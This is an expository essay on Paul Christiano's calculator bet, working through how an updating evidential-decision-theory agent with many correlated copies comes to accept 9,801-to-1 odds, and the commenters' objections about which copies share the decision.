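# The calculator bet: does evidential decision theory count the same evidence twice?

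## The calculator bet and the ideas it uses

The calculator bet is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The computer scientist Paul Christiano published it in 2021. In it, many copies of one agent each consult an unreliable calculator about the same mathematical statement, and each copy whose calculator calls the statement true may bet on it. Many philosophers find it reasonable for an agent to revise its beliefs when it sees new evidence, and to choose whichever act would be the best news about the world. An agent that does both can end up betting as if it were 99.99% sure of the statement, although it knows that the calculator is wrong one time in a hundred.

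### The case

In Christiano's example, the statement X is that 139926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314159, which means that some whole number has a square that leaves a remainder of 139926 when divided by 314159. The agent has not worked out whether X is true and starts with a probability of 50%. This is a natural starting point because 314159 is prime, and for an odd prime exactly half of the non-zero remainders are quadratic residues. The agent then checks X on a calculator that is 99% reliable because a random fault corrupts the answer one time in a hundred. The reading (what the display shows) is "X is true". At what odds should the agent now bet on X?

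The obvious answer is 99%, which is also what ordinary probability theory gives. Conditioning on evidence means discarding every possibility the evidence excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The new probability of X is therefore the old probability of "X and this reading" divided by the old probability of the reading, which here is (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.99. An agent that is 99% sure of X breaks even when it risks $99 to win $1, so its break-even odds are 99 to 1.

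Suppose someone runs 10,000 different statements of this kind through the calculator, half of them true. She will get about 5,000 readings of "true", of which about 4,950 are right and 50 are wrong. If she bets at 99 to 1 on every one of those readings, she wins $4,950 and loses $4,950. If she bets at 999 to 1, she still wins $4,950 but loses $49,950. Christiano thinks that 99% is clearly correct and that the higher figure is a mistake, though he allows that intuitions can be wrong and that very large universes may have strange consequences.

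Two other thought experiments use calculators but ask different questions. In Vladimir Nesov's 2011 case, an agent has seen one answer on a calculator's display and must decide what to write on a test paper in a counterfactual world where the display showed the opposite. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill compares two calculators that differ only in when they print a minus sign, and asks whether there is any fact about whether they run the same algorithm.

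### Why the bet is about mathematics

The arithmetic above would be the same if X were a statement about the weather. Christiano chose a mathematical statement because its truth is the same for every copy of the agent. If 139926 is a quadratic residue modulo 314159, it is one everywhere. The calculators' errors, however, vary from copy to copy. Among a thousand copies with a thousand calculators, about 990 will get the correct reading and about 10, at random, will get the wrong one. If X were about a quantum coin toss, it might be true for some copies and false for others, and we would have to keep track of how many copies lived where the coin landed heads.

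It is not obvious that anyone can be 50% sure of a mathematical statement such as X. Under the standard axioms of probability, every logical truth has probability 1, so an ideal reasoner would already know whether X is true. MacAskill relays a version of this objection to theories that assign probabilities to what would follow if a computation had a different output. According to the objection, no genuine probability function can do this, because it must assign probability 1 to all logical facts and their consequences.

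Real reasoners, by contrast, are uncertain about some mathematical facts. Someone who has never looked up the millionth decimal digit of π should accept a bet at good odds that it is not a 7, but should not bet her house on it. She is uncertain because she has not worked out the digit, and she can treat this uncertainty much as she treats uncertainty about a face-down card. This is called logical uncertainty. A general theory of it is hard to construct, but the calculator bet needs only two possibilities, each with probability one half, and an error rate that does not depend on which of them is true. A reader who finds even this too loose can replace X with a constant of nature that has the same value everywhere and that nobody has yet measured.

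### Evidential and causal decision theory

The expected utility of an act is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. The disagreement is over which probability to use. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), it should be the probability of the outcome conditional on the act. For an act A with possible outcomes O₁ to Oₙ,

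EU(A) = U(O₁) · P(O₁ | A) + … + U(Oₙ) · P(Oₙ | A),

and the agent should choose the act for which this sum is highest. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a simple example. A student thinks that she has a 90% chance of passing an exam if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Passing without having had any fun is worth 1 to her, failing without fun −8, passing with fun 5, and failing with fun −2. Studying then comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. She should study.

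Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the conditional probability with a judgement about what the act would cause. One works out what would happen if the agent did A, holding fixed everything A has no causal influence on. The two theories agree in the student's case because studying causes passing. They can disagree when an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

The prisoner's dilemma can be such a case. Two prisoners decide separately whether to confess. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves eight years. Each cares only about her own sentence. If the two are so alike that one is 80% confident her partner will choose as she does, then by EDT, staying silent has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4, and confessing has 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4, so she should stay silent.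 A causal decision theorist points out that her choice has no effect on her partner's. Confessing saves her one year if her partner stays silent and three if her partner confesses, so she should confess whatever she believes her partner will do.

If the prisoners are exact copies who reason identically from identical inputs, the 80% rises to practically 100%, and the evidential comparison becomes one year against five. These prisoners are correlated copies, which are agents whose choices are so similar that one agent's choice is strong evidence of the others'. In the calculator bet, every copy with the reading "X is true" faces the same question with the same information, so one copy's acceptance is excellent evidence that the rest accept too.

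Defenders of CDT object that EDT mistakes good news for good results, because the prisoner's silence is evidence that her partner will stay silent too but does not cause him to. Defenders of EDT reply that if she knows her twin will match her and still weighs up "he stays silent and I confess", she is giving weight to an outcome that she does not believe can happen. The most famous problem of this type is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has filled a box or left it empty according to a forecast of the agent's choice. Schwarz notes that philosophers have argued over it for more than fifty years and are nowhere near consensus. The calculator bet does not require settling this dispute, because it concerns only what an agent who follows EDT will do.

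### Credences and odds

A credence is a degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Betting odds are terms that an agent will accept. The two usually match, so a credence of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1, and many writers define credences by the bets an agent is willing to make. But the match depends on the stakes being what they appear to be. Suppose a bookmaker offers a bet that a fair coin will land heads, and pays any winnings twice but collects any loss only once. A gambler with a credence of 0.5 in heads will risk up to $2 for each nominal $1 of winnings. An onlooker who knew only the nominal terms, and not that the winnings are doubled, would wrongly conclude that her credence in heads was two thirds.

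When an agent bets at surprising odds, its beliefs may be wrong, the stakes may differ from the stated ones, or both may be true. In the calculator bet, the number of copies that win or lose depends on whether X is true, so the stakes do too.

### Beliefs about which observer one is

When an agent has copies, it can know everything about what the world is like and still not know which inhabitant it is. Beliefs about which inhabitant one is are usually called self-locating beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that someone was making a mess, and now he also believed that he was the one making it. David Lewis offered a purer case, in which two gods know every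 fact about their world, including that one lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. Similarly, an agent that knew that X was true and that ten of a thousand calculators were faulty would not know, before looking at the display, whether its own was faulty.

Philosophers have proposed several rules for moving between beliefs of this kind and beliefs about the world. In *Anthropics*, Tristan Cook explains the main ones in a common form. Each rule starts with prior probabilities for the possible worlds and counts the observers in each world whose evidence is exactly the same as one's own. The rules differ in how they use this count.

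Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one multiplies each world's prior probability by that count, then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If a fair coin decides whether there will be one person (heads) or ten people (tails), and a person knows only that she exists, SIA gives tails a probability of 10/11. According to the LessWrong reference page *Self-Indication Assumption*, Dennis Dieks devised the rule in 1992 to rebut the Doomsday argument, which holds that our early place in human history is evidence that humanity will end early. Nick Bostrom instead uses "SIA" for an additional premise, which yields this rule when combined with the self-sampling assumption.

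Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a person reasons as if she were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. She weights each world by the share of that class, within that world, that has her evidence. If the reference class in the coin example is all people, the person's probability for tails stays at 1/2, because everyone who exists in either world knows what she knows.

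SSA leaves the choice of reference class open, and different choices can give very different answers. The minimal reference class is at one extreme and contains only the observers with exactly one's own evidence. According to *The questions and classes of SSA*, this is one of only two natural choices, the other being the class of everything that has ever existed. With the minimal class, the share of the class that has one's evidence is 100% in every world with at least one such observer. The agent can therefore rule out worlds in which nobody has its evidence, but the relative probabilities of the remaining worlds stay the same.

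This matters a lot with the thousand copies who have calculators. About 990 of them see "X is true" if X is true, and about 10 do if X is false.

| Rule | Weight if X is true | Weight if X is false | Probability of X after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 990 | 10 | 99% |
| SSA, with all thousand copies as the class | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| SSA, with the minimal reference class | 1 | 1 | 50% |

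SIA and the broad form of SSA agree here because the total number of copies is the same whether or not X is true. They also agree with ordinary conditioning. In the last row, the minimal rule leaves the agent's probability for X unchanged, even though the agent has consulted a calculator that is 99% reliable. This is because the rule uses only the fact that somebody gets the reading "X is true", and in a large enough world somebody gets it whether or not X is true.

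### Choosing before or after one looks

A related question is when an agent should fix the probabilities it uses to choose. An updateful agent conditions on what it has observed, then picks the best act by its new beliefs. An updateless agent uses its prior beliefs to pick the best policy, which is a plan that assigns an act to each observation it might make. It then does what the policy assigns to the observation it has actually made.

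This usually makes no difference, but it does when the reward in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the agent for $100. On heads, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if it would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails. An updateful agent that cares only about its own money, and believes that heads did not happen, keeps the $100. An updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 ex ante (before anyone had seen the coin). Many people find this perverse, since the agent pays for a prize it already knows it will never get.

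The calculator bet doesn't raise this problem, because all the copies exist and nobody pays for the sake of an outcome that didn't happen. But the distinction between updateful and updateless agents still applies. An updateful agent enters the bet assigning X a probability of 99%. An updateless agent goes back to 50% and asks how the policy "accept whenever the reading is 'X is true'" would turn out for all the copies together.

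### Christiano's four assumptions

EDT alone does not produce the 99.99% figure. Christiano lists four further conditions under which it appears.

The agent has impartial values, meaning that it cares about the total dollars that all its copies win and lose. Its utility rises in proportion to that total, so it is not risk-averse. The dollars stand for anything an impartial agent might want more of. Christiano, for example, suggests a wager in which the prize is the happiness of some number of people and the agent does not mind who is responsible for it.

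The universe is very big, and many copies of the agent face exactly this decision. Christiano finds this plausible for several reasons, and he thinks the best is the interpretation of quantum mechanics without collapse, on which every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. All these copies exist in one world, so when the agent adds up their winnings, it is counting money that actual people receive. Caring about that is much less contentious than caring about the fortunes of people who might have existed.

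It also treats its uncertainty about mathematics like any other uncertainty, so the 50% for X and the 1% for a faulty calculator can go into the same sum.

Finally, the agent updates before it chooses. It first conditions on the calculator's reading, then compares the expected utility conditional on accepting the bet with the expected utility conditional on declining it. Of the four ideas, a newcomer would probably be least inclined to question this one, since it only requires the agent to learn from the calculator before betting.

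## How an updating evidential agent reaches 99.99 per cent

Christiano works through a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. The bet suits someone who is more than 99.9% sure of X. An agent that is 99% sure and considers only its own money should refuse, because it would lose about $9 on average (0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000). But an agent that meets Christiano's four assumptions accepts.

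### The bet line by line

In *EDT with updating double counts*, the post that introduced the bet, Christiano writes N for the number of copies that face the decision. To make the steps easier to follow, let N be 1,000 and let exactly ten of the calculators be faulty. One copy sees "X is true" on its display and reasons as follows.

1. A calculator shows this reading 99% of the time if X is true and 1% of the time if X is false. X started at 50%, so it is now at 99%.
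2. Suppose the agent accepts. Every other copy with this reading is going through the same reasoning with the same information, so they all accept too.
3. If X is true, 990 copies have this reading. Each wins $1, for a total gain of $990.
4. If X is false, ten copies have this reading. Each loses $1,000, for a total loss of $10,000.
5. The expected total is 0.99 × $990 − 0.01 × $10,000 = $980.10 − $100 = $880.10.
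6. If the agent declines, the others decline as well, and the total is zero.

For any N, the sum in step 5 is 0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N, or about 0.88N dollars, so the agent takes the bet. Christiano leaves out the copies whose calculators show "X is false", and some readers of the post dispute this omission.

The evidential part of the reasoning is step 2, where the copies are in the same position as the identical prisoners. But accepting gives the agent no further evidence about X. It already knows its own reading, so X is 99% likely whether or not it accepts. The choice is evidence only about how many other copies bet.

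The same policy looks terrible before anyone has seen a display. X is then 50% likely, so the expected total is 0.5 × $990 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$4,505. For any N it is 0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N, or about −4.5N dollars.

The average result over a long run of such bets matches the ex ante figure. Suppose the thousand copies bet this way on 100 statements, half of them true. They win $990 on each of the 50 true statements, $49,500 in total, and lose $10,000 on each of the 50 false ones, $500,000 in total. Their net loss is $450,500, or $4,505 per statement.

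The arithmetic behind the $880.10 is correct, though. Over those 100 statements, the displays show "true" 50,000 times, 49,500 times correctly and 500 times wrongly. If we asked the copy behind each of these readings how much all the copies together win or lose on its statement, we would get 49,500 answers of "$990 up" and 500 of "$10,000 down", which average exactly $880.10. But this average counts the $990 gain on each true statement 990 times, once for every copy that reports it, and the $10,000 loss on each false statement only ten times.

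An updateful agent maximises what *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* calls ex interim expected utility, which is expected utility calculated from the beliefs the agent holds when it acts. In the calculator bet, accepting has positive ex interim value but negative ex ante value.

### Why the odds are squared

We can now find the worst odds the agent will accept. Let p be the prior probability of X, r the reliability of the calculator, and L the loss for each $1 of possible gain. The updated value of accepting is

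P(X | reading) × rN − P(not X | reading) × (1 − r)N × L.

The agent is indifferent when this is zero, which happens when

L = [P(X | reading) / P(not X | reading)] × [r / (1 − r)].

The first bracket is the odds on X after the reading. By Bayes' theorem, these are the prior odds multiplied by r / (1 − r). The break-even odds are therefore

L = [p / (1 − p)] × [r / (1 − r)]².

L does not depend on N. With a prior of 50% and a reliability of 99%, L is 99², or 9,801. Someone who cared only about her own money would need a credence of 9,801/9,802, about 99.99%, to accept such terms. Ordinary conditioning applies the factor r / (1 − r) only once and gives odds of 99 to 1.

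The squared factor would be correct if two calculators with independent faults had both shown "X is true". The agent has seen only one calculator, but it bets as if a second had confirmed the first.

The exaggeration gets worse as the calculator gets more reliable. If the calculator is right half the time, r / (1 − r) is 1 and squaring it makes no difference. At 90% reliability, the agent accepts odds of 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and at 99.9% it accepts 998,001 to 1 instead of 999 to 1. If X starts at 1%, a reading of "true" from the 99% calculator should raise its probability to 50%, but the updating agent will still risk $99 to win $1.

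The agent still accepts a bet that risks $9,800 to gain $1, because its expected gain after updating is just above zero. Ex ante, the policy loses an average of about $48.50 per copy, even counting the copies that never bet.

The numbered steps use the reading twice. It raises the probability of X to 99% in step 1, and it determines how many copies win or lose in steps 3 and 4. Either use alone would give the normal odds of 99 to 1, but together they give 9,801 to 1. A single agent with no copies would condition on the reading and bet at 99 to 1. A group of copies that kept the probability of X at 50% and only counted bettors would weigh an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.99N against an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.01N × L, and would also break even at 99 to 1.

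This is what Christiano means by double counting. He thinks an impartial EDT agent has to count the copies, because it cares about everyone's winnings and everyone's choice correlates with its own. A possible world with twice as many such copies therefore matters twice as much. So he locates the mistake in the conditioning in step 1, and would have the agent weigh the two possibilities by their prior probabilities instead. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* lists double counting among the objections that lead people to give up either EDT or the usual rules for updating self-locating beliefs.

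### How many copies it takes

Christiano assumes a very big universe, but the strange odds begin to rise as soon as there is a second copy. The calculations from here on are not in Christiano's post, but they follow from its premises when we change one at a time.

Suppose there are N copies and each calculator has a 1% chance of error, independently of the rest. An agent that sees "true" knows of one copy with that reading for certain, namely itself. It expects 99% of the other N − 1 copies to share the reading if X is true, and 1% of them if X is false. The break-even odds are

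L = 99 × (1 + 0.99(N − 1)) / (1 + 0.01(N − 1)).

| Number of copies | Expected bettors if X is true | Expected bettors if X is false | Break-even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 1.01 | 195 to 1 |
| 10 | 9.91 | 1.09 | 900 to 1 |
| 100 | 99.01 | 1.99 | 4,926 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 990.01 | 10.99 | 8,918 to 1 |
| 10,000 | 9,900.01 | 100.99 | 9,705 to 1 |

The mechanism is clearest with two copies. If X is true, the other copy almost certainly reads "true" as well and wins a second dollar. If X is false, the other copy almost certainly reads "false" and doesn't bet, so only one copy loses. The agent therefore values a win at nearly two dollars and a loss at little more than one stake. It will risk $150 to win $1, with an updated expectation of about 46 cents, although ex ante the same policy loses the pair 51 cents on average. When both copies win, each has counted the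 full two dollars in favour of betting, whereas a loss is usually counted only by the one copy that misread.

With a hundred copies, the odds are about 4,900 to 1, half of the full 9,801 to 1. An agent whose calculator is wrong can expect about one other copy's calculator to be wrong too, so its own loss is still a large part of the total. The odds get close to 9,801 to 1 only when there are enough copies that the agent's own loss is a small part of the combined loss of all the copies with wrong calculators. With a 1% error rate, this takes thousands of copies, and a more reliable calculator would require more.

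The table gives 8,918 to 1 for a thousand copies, while the example with exactly ten faulty calculators gives 9,801 to 1. The figures differ because, when faults are independent, the agent's own error doesn't make any other copy's error less likely. If X is false, the agent therefore expects 9.99 other copies to have misread, compared with nine when exactly ten calculators are faulty. The difference disappears as N grows.

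### When the odds return to 99 to 1

The calculation also assumes that errors vary between copies. Suppose instead that a single fault affects every calculator, so that they are all right or all wrong together. An agent that sees "true" then knows that all N copies see "true", whether or not X is true. Accepting wins N dollars if X is true and loses N × L dollars if X is false, so the agent breaks even when 0.99 = 0.01L, at odds of 99 to 1.

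Real calculators might not fail independently. One commenter on *EDT with updating double counts* points out that the split into 0.99N and 0.01N depends on the kind of big universe the copies live in and the kind of randomness that affects the calculators. If the copies are in quantum branches that separated only after the agent started the calculator, a bug in the program will give the same wrong answer in nearly all of them. A cosmic ray might flip a bit in memory in some branches and not in others. Copies on distant planets in a vast universe could have unrelated faults of either kind.

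Even a few shared faults make a large difference. Suppose the error rate is still 1% and N is very large, but one fault in a hundred hits every calculator at once. If X is false and the agent has misread it, there is a 1% chance that everybody has misread it. This raises the expected share of misreaders from 1% to about 2%, and the break-even odds fall from 9,801:1 to 4,950:1. If half of all faults are shared, the odds are about 196:1. The 99.99% figure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, and anyone applying the argument to a real device would have to defend that assumption.

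The effect also requires the statement to have the same truth value for every copy. Suppose instead that each copy has its own hidden fair coin and a 99% reliable detector that reports whether it landed heads. Among a large number N of copies, about 0.495N get a correct report of heads and about 0.005N get a mistaken one. A copy that sees "heads" becomes 99% sure about its own coin but learns almost nothing about how many coins landed heads overall. If every copy with that report bets on heads, the group wins about 0.495N dollars and loses about 0.005N × L, so it breaks even at 99 to 1.

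The odds at which an agent breaks even depend on its values as well as the facts. An agent that cares only about its own money wins $1 if X is true and loses L if X is false. It is 99% sure of X, so it breaks even at 99 to 1. The number of copies betting alongside it makes no difference, even if it is certain that they will all do as it does.

The agent may also care about other copies' money at a discount. Suppose it values a dollar for another copy as much as a cent for itself. With a hundred copies, this weak concern makes little difference, and the break-even odds are about 194 to 1. With 10,000 copies, the odds are about 4,950 to 1, and they approach 9,801 to 1 as the number of copies grows. In a big enough universe, some fixed concern for each copy, however small, is enough to make the agent bet in the strange way.

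An agent might instead care about the average result. If it averages over only the copies that bet, the number of bettors cancels and the odds are again 99 to 1. If it averages over all N copies, including those that don't bet, it divides the total by a constant, so the odds remain 9,801 to 1.

### Is this still evidential decision theory?

One commenter on Christiano's post argued that the agent in the calculation is not following EDT. EDT needs a utility for every combination of act and outcome, and the commenter claimed that no such utilities exist for an agent that sums over its copies, because the copies are split across possible worlds with different outcomes.

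The commenter's example was an agent that wins $1,000 in a game without knowing what its chances were. If it later learns that it was almost certain to win, it will value the $1,000 far more than if it learns that it had one chance in a million, so the same prize seems to have two different utilities. He concluded that such an agent, which values nonexistent and causally disconnected people, needs a different kind of decision theory, and he doubted that anyone could make one consistent.

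Christiano answered that by EDT he means the usual comparison of expected utilities conditional on each action. He thinks the amount of money the agent and its copies earn is a perfectly good function of the outcome. Another commenter added that the copies in the calculator bet are spread over one big world, for instance on different planets, so a single outcome can include them all. They are not spread over possible worlds in the philosopher's sense of alternative ways that everything might have been.

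This reply seems right. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook, has a simple test for whether a table of acts and states is adequate for calculating expected utility with conditional probabilities. Each act combined with each state must settle everything the agent cares about. The calculator bet passes:

| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The copies win 0.99N dollars | The copies lose 10N dollars |
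| Decline | No money changes hands | No money changes hands |

The agent first adds up the money of people who all exist within one cell of this table. It then averages across the cells in a row, using probabilities in the normal way. The commenter's objection conflates these two operations.

His example of the $1,000 prize has a similar answer. For an impartial agent, the outcome includes how the other copies did as well as "This copy won $1,000". If the agent learns that a win was almost certain, it learns that nearly all its copies won, whereas if a win was a one-in-a-million fluke, nearly all of them lost. It is not odd to value these outcomes differently. A doctor who hears that one patient has recovered from an infection will be more pleased if she then learns that nearly everyone recovers, and this doesn't mean that she has no settled view of what a recovery is worth.

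The objection would be stronger if some of the copies did not exist. The second commenter found one such case at the end of the post, where only one of two agents is real and its decision affects the other's money. He observed that Christiano treats this case as suspect. He also conceded that writers on updateless decision theory often let an outcome depend on what the agent would do in other possible worlds, and sometimes in contradictory ones, but he thought one could always reinterpret these worlds as simulations inside the actual one, such as a predictor's model of the agent. The calculator bet needs no such reinterpretation, because all its copies exist.

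## Which copies share the decision

The calculation so far counts only the copies that read "X is true". Christiano deliberately leaves out those that read "X is false". He accepts that an agent's choice may be correlated with those of copies that saw something else, or even of quite different people, but says this doesn't change the result.

One commenter on his post says the problem comes entirely from leaving these copies out. If X starts at 50%, a copy that reads "false" is in exactly the same kind of position as one that reads "true". The commenter argues that an agent that cares about its copies should therefore care about every copy whose behaviour it can easily predict.

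Which of them is right depends on whether the copies that read "false" have a bet of their own to accept.

### When every copy bets on its own reading

Suppose every copy can bet that its own calculator is right. A copy that reads "true" bets on X, and a copy that reads "false" bets against it. Each wins $1 if its calculator is right and loses $1,000 if it is wrong. Suppose also that if one copy accepts the bet, they all do.

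With a thousand copies and exactly ten faulty calculators, 990 copies win and ten lose whether X is true or false. The total is $990 − $10,000 = −$9,010, so the agent should decline. It is still 99% sure of X after looking at its display, but this makes no difference because the total is the same either way. For N copies and a loss of L dollars per dollar of gain, the total is 0.99N − 0.01N × L, so the break-even odds are 99 to 1. The ex ante calculation gives the same total, so updating first does no harm.

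The result also holds for any number of copies, whether or not the faults are independent. In Christiano's version, a few faults that hit every calculator at once sharply lower the odds. Here the agent expects 1% of the calculators to be wrong however the faults arise, and only that expected number enters the total. The commenter who objected to leaving out the "false" readers wrote that the kind of universe and the kind of randomness would probably stop mattering once both groups were in the sum.

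All of this depends on the copies deciding alike despite their different readings. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* distinguishes being in the same epistemic situation from making the same decision, though the word "copy" can cover both. Agents could plausibly share one without the other. Two agents with identical evidence might still choose differently because of unconscious factors, and two agents with different evidence might choose alike if the difference has no bearing on the choice. Vincent Conitzer relies on a case of the second kind in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), where the two agents see different things but their positions are symmetric.

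A narrower rule appears in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), which studies games whose player may forget what it knew or did earlier. Decision points that the player cannot tell apart form an "information set". Under the paper's evidential rule, a player considering a change of plan assumes that it would make the same change everywhere in the current information set and keep to the original plan everywhere else. The paper pairs this rule with a way of forming beliefs that differs from ordinary conditioning, so its player is not Christiano's updating agent. But we can still use its assumption about which choices change together.

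Copies that read "true" and copies that read "false" can tell their situations apart, so they belong to different information sets. Under the narrow rule, a copy that reads "true" treats the other group's choices as fixed. The other group's winnings are then the same whether the copy accepts or declines, so they cancel out of the comparison. This leaves Christiano's original sum, and the agent again accepts odds of up to 9,801 to 1, even though every copy has its own bet.

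There is also a middle ground. Suppose that the copies with the agent's own reading are certain to match it. Let c be the amount by which its own acceptance, compared with its declining, raises the probability that a copy with the opposite reading accepts. In a large population, the break-even odds are

L = (0.9801 + 0.0099c) / (0.0001 + 0.0099c).

| Link to copies with the opposite reading (c) | Break-even odds |
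|---|---|
| 0 | 9,801 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 4,926 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 900 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 195 to 1 |
| 1 | 99 to 1 |

Even a weak link makes a large difference, because the agent is 99% sure that X is true, and if it is, the copies that read "false" lose money by betting. A slight increase in the chance that they bet therefore adds a lot to the expected loss. The agent would get anywhere near 9,801 to 1 when everyone has a bet only if it thought its choice was almost no evidence about theirs. This is hard to believe when X starts at 50%, since swapping "X" and "not X" turns either copy's reasoning into the other's.

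The claim that only copies with the same reading share the decision is much more plausible when the prior for X isn't 50%. Suppose the prior is 1%. A copy that reads "true" is then 50% sure of X, while a copy that reads "false" is about 99.99% sure that X is false. The two have no reason to accept the same odds, and doing so would be a bad policy, because copies that read "true" should bet only at even odds or better. An updating agent that reads "true" will still risk $99 to win $1 if it counts only the copies that share its reading. The commenter's argument was explicitly about a prior of 50% and doesn't cover every version of the bet.

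### When only a bet on X is available

Suppose instead that nobody offers a bet against X. A copy that reads "false" then has no bet worth accepting, so it neither wins nor loses. Christiano calculated this version of the bet, and the updating agent accepts it.

How closely the two groups' reasoning is linked does not matter here. Even if the agent is certain that every copy follows the rule "accept a bet on what the calculator shows, if there is one" and cares about every copy equally, the copies that read "false" contribute zero dollars to the sum in both states of X. The break-even odds therefore remain 9,801 to 1, and Christiano's claim holds for this version.

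To say that the copies decide alike has to mean that they treat their own readings in the same way, not that they all bet on the same statement. If all N copies bet on X, even those whose calculators read "false", they win N dollars if X is true and lose N × L if it is false. A copy that reads "true" then breaks even at 99 to 1. Although that figure looks right, the policy loses an average of $49 per copy at those odds, because X is only 50% likely before anyone reads a calculator. The copies that read "false" would also reject the policy, since they give X a probability of 1% and would want odds of 99 to 1 in their favour before betting on it.

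### When one group gets the offer and the other does not

A participant in the discussion described a third arrangement, in which a random choice decides whether the copies that read "true" or the copies that read "false" can bet, so the two groups never bet in the same round. This brings the double counting back, even though it looks like a fairer version of the two-sided bet because neither reading has an advantage.

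Suppose a fair coin picks the "true" group. The coin has nothing to do with X, so a copy that reads "true" and gets an offer is still 99% sure of X. If X is true, 990 copies bet, including this one, and all of them win; if X is false, ten copies bet and all of them lose. The copies that read "false" have no bet. They would have accepted one if the coin had landed the other way, but that brings in no money, so an updateful agent ignores it. The break-even odds are again 9,801 to 1.

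Before the toss, the same policy is equally likely to apply to the 990 copies whose calculators are right or to the ten whose calculators are wrong. At the original stakes, the expected loss is again $4,505.

All the copies must share a single coin. If the copies live on many planets and each planet tosses its own coin, about half of each group gets an offer. If X is true, about 0.495N copies win and 0.005N lose, and the numbers are the same if X is false. An agent that expects all the bettors to decide alike then breaks even at 99 to 1. A rule that forbids both groups from betting on the same planet is therefore not enough, because the sum includes every planet where a correlated copy has a bet.

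| Arrangement | Linked bettors if X is true | Linked bettors if X is false | Break-even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone bets on their own reading, and all decide alike | 0.99N win, 0.01N lose | 0.99N win, 0.01N lose | 99 to 1 |
| Everyone bets on their own reading, but only copies with the same reading decide alike | 0.99N win | 0.01N lose | 9,801 to 1 |
| Only a bet on X is available | 0.99N win | 0.01N lose | 9,801 to 1 |
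| One coin for all copies picks the "true" group | 0.99N win | 0.01N lose | 9,801 to 1 |
| Each planet tosses its own coin, and all decide alike | 0.495N win, 0.005N lose | 0.495N win, 0.005N lose | 99 to 1 |

The commenter is right if both groups are offered bets and their decisions are correlated, but Christiano is right if only one group is offered a bet. His original wording mentions only an opportunity to bet on X, which fits the second case.

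The never-both arrangement comes from a conjecture about reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by strengthening behaviour that tends to come before a reward. In the conjecture, many identical learners play the bet repeatedly, and each receives a reward in proportion to what the whole group wins or loses. They share a random seed, so they all try the same actions when they explore at random. The participant argued that they would learn to take the losing bet. With a thousand learners and the original stakes, a winning round gives 990 of them a reward of 990 for having bet, while a losing round gives only ten of them a penalty of 10,000. Winning and losing rounds are equally common, so the rewards for betting add up to nearly ten times the penalties, even though the group loses $4,505 per round on average. The argument depends on the never-both rule, because if both groups bet in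 every round, each learner would see a loss of $9,010 every time and would soon stop. It also depends on the shared seed, because a learner that explored independently would change the group's total only by its own win or loss. This is an argument about what training would do, not an experimental result, and it would fail for a training method that gave every round the same weight regardless of how many learners bet in it.

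### Bets on other statements

Christiano's remark about correlations also covers people who are doing something totally different. But a universe large enough to hold many copies facing a bet on X probably also holds many copies facing the same kind of bet on another statement, with equally reliable calculators. If the agent's choice is evidence about their choices, the sum should include those bets too.

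Suppose there is one other such statement, Y, with another thousand copies, and only a bet on Y is available to them. The agent has seen no reading about Y, so it still gives Y a probability of 50%. It expects the bets on Y to lose $4,505, the ex ante figure. This outweighs the $880.10 that it expects from the bets on X, so it declines. With K other statements, each with N copies, the break-even odds are

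L = (0.9801 + 0.495K) / (0.0001 + 0.005K).

The break-even odds are about 289 to 1 with one other statement, 118 to 1 with ten, and 101 to 1 with a hundred. The agent has updated only about X, so as K grows, most of the sum comes from bets about which it has learned nothing, and for those it uses the ex ante probabilities. An agent that expects a long series of such bets, and takes its present choice as strong evidence of its later ones, would refuse for the same reason.

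How much this helps depends on how strongly a choice about X is evidence about a choice about Y. The link is plausible when the two statements differ only in their numbers and the agents run through the same reasoning. Under the narrow rule from *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, there is no link, because an agent can tell a bet on X from a bet on Y. The original problem also returns in full if we stipulate that the offer is made only once, for one statement. Wide correlation therefore makes the strange verdict rarer but does not remove it.

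### Whether the extra bettors justify the bet

Another commenter accepts that the two-sided bet is bad at long odds but thinks that the agent should take the one-sided bet. On this view, the number of copies that bet along with the agent is a further effect of its decision, and updating EDT is correct to include it. What looks like a second update is only the step of working out how many copies bet in each case. (The commenter added a warning about being sleep deprived.)

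The commenter's example has a thousand copies and a bet that wins $10 or loses $1,000 (odds of 100 to 1). In the two-sided version, 990 copies win a total of $9,900 and ten lose a total of $10,000, for a net loss of $100 whether or not X is true. In the one-sided version, the sum leaves out the winners if X is false and the losers if X is true. The commenter calls this a real improvement in value, because a copy in a world where X is true no longer risks losing money.

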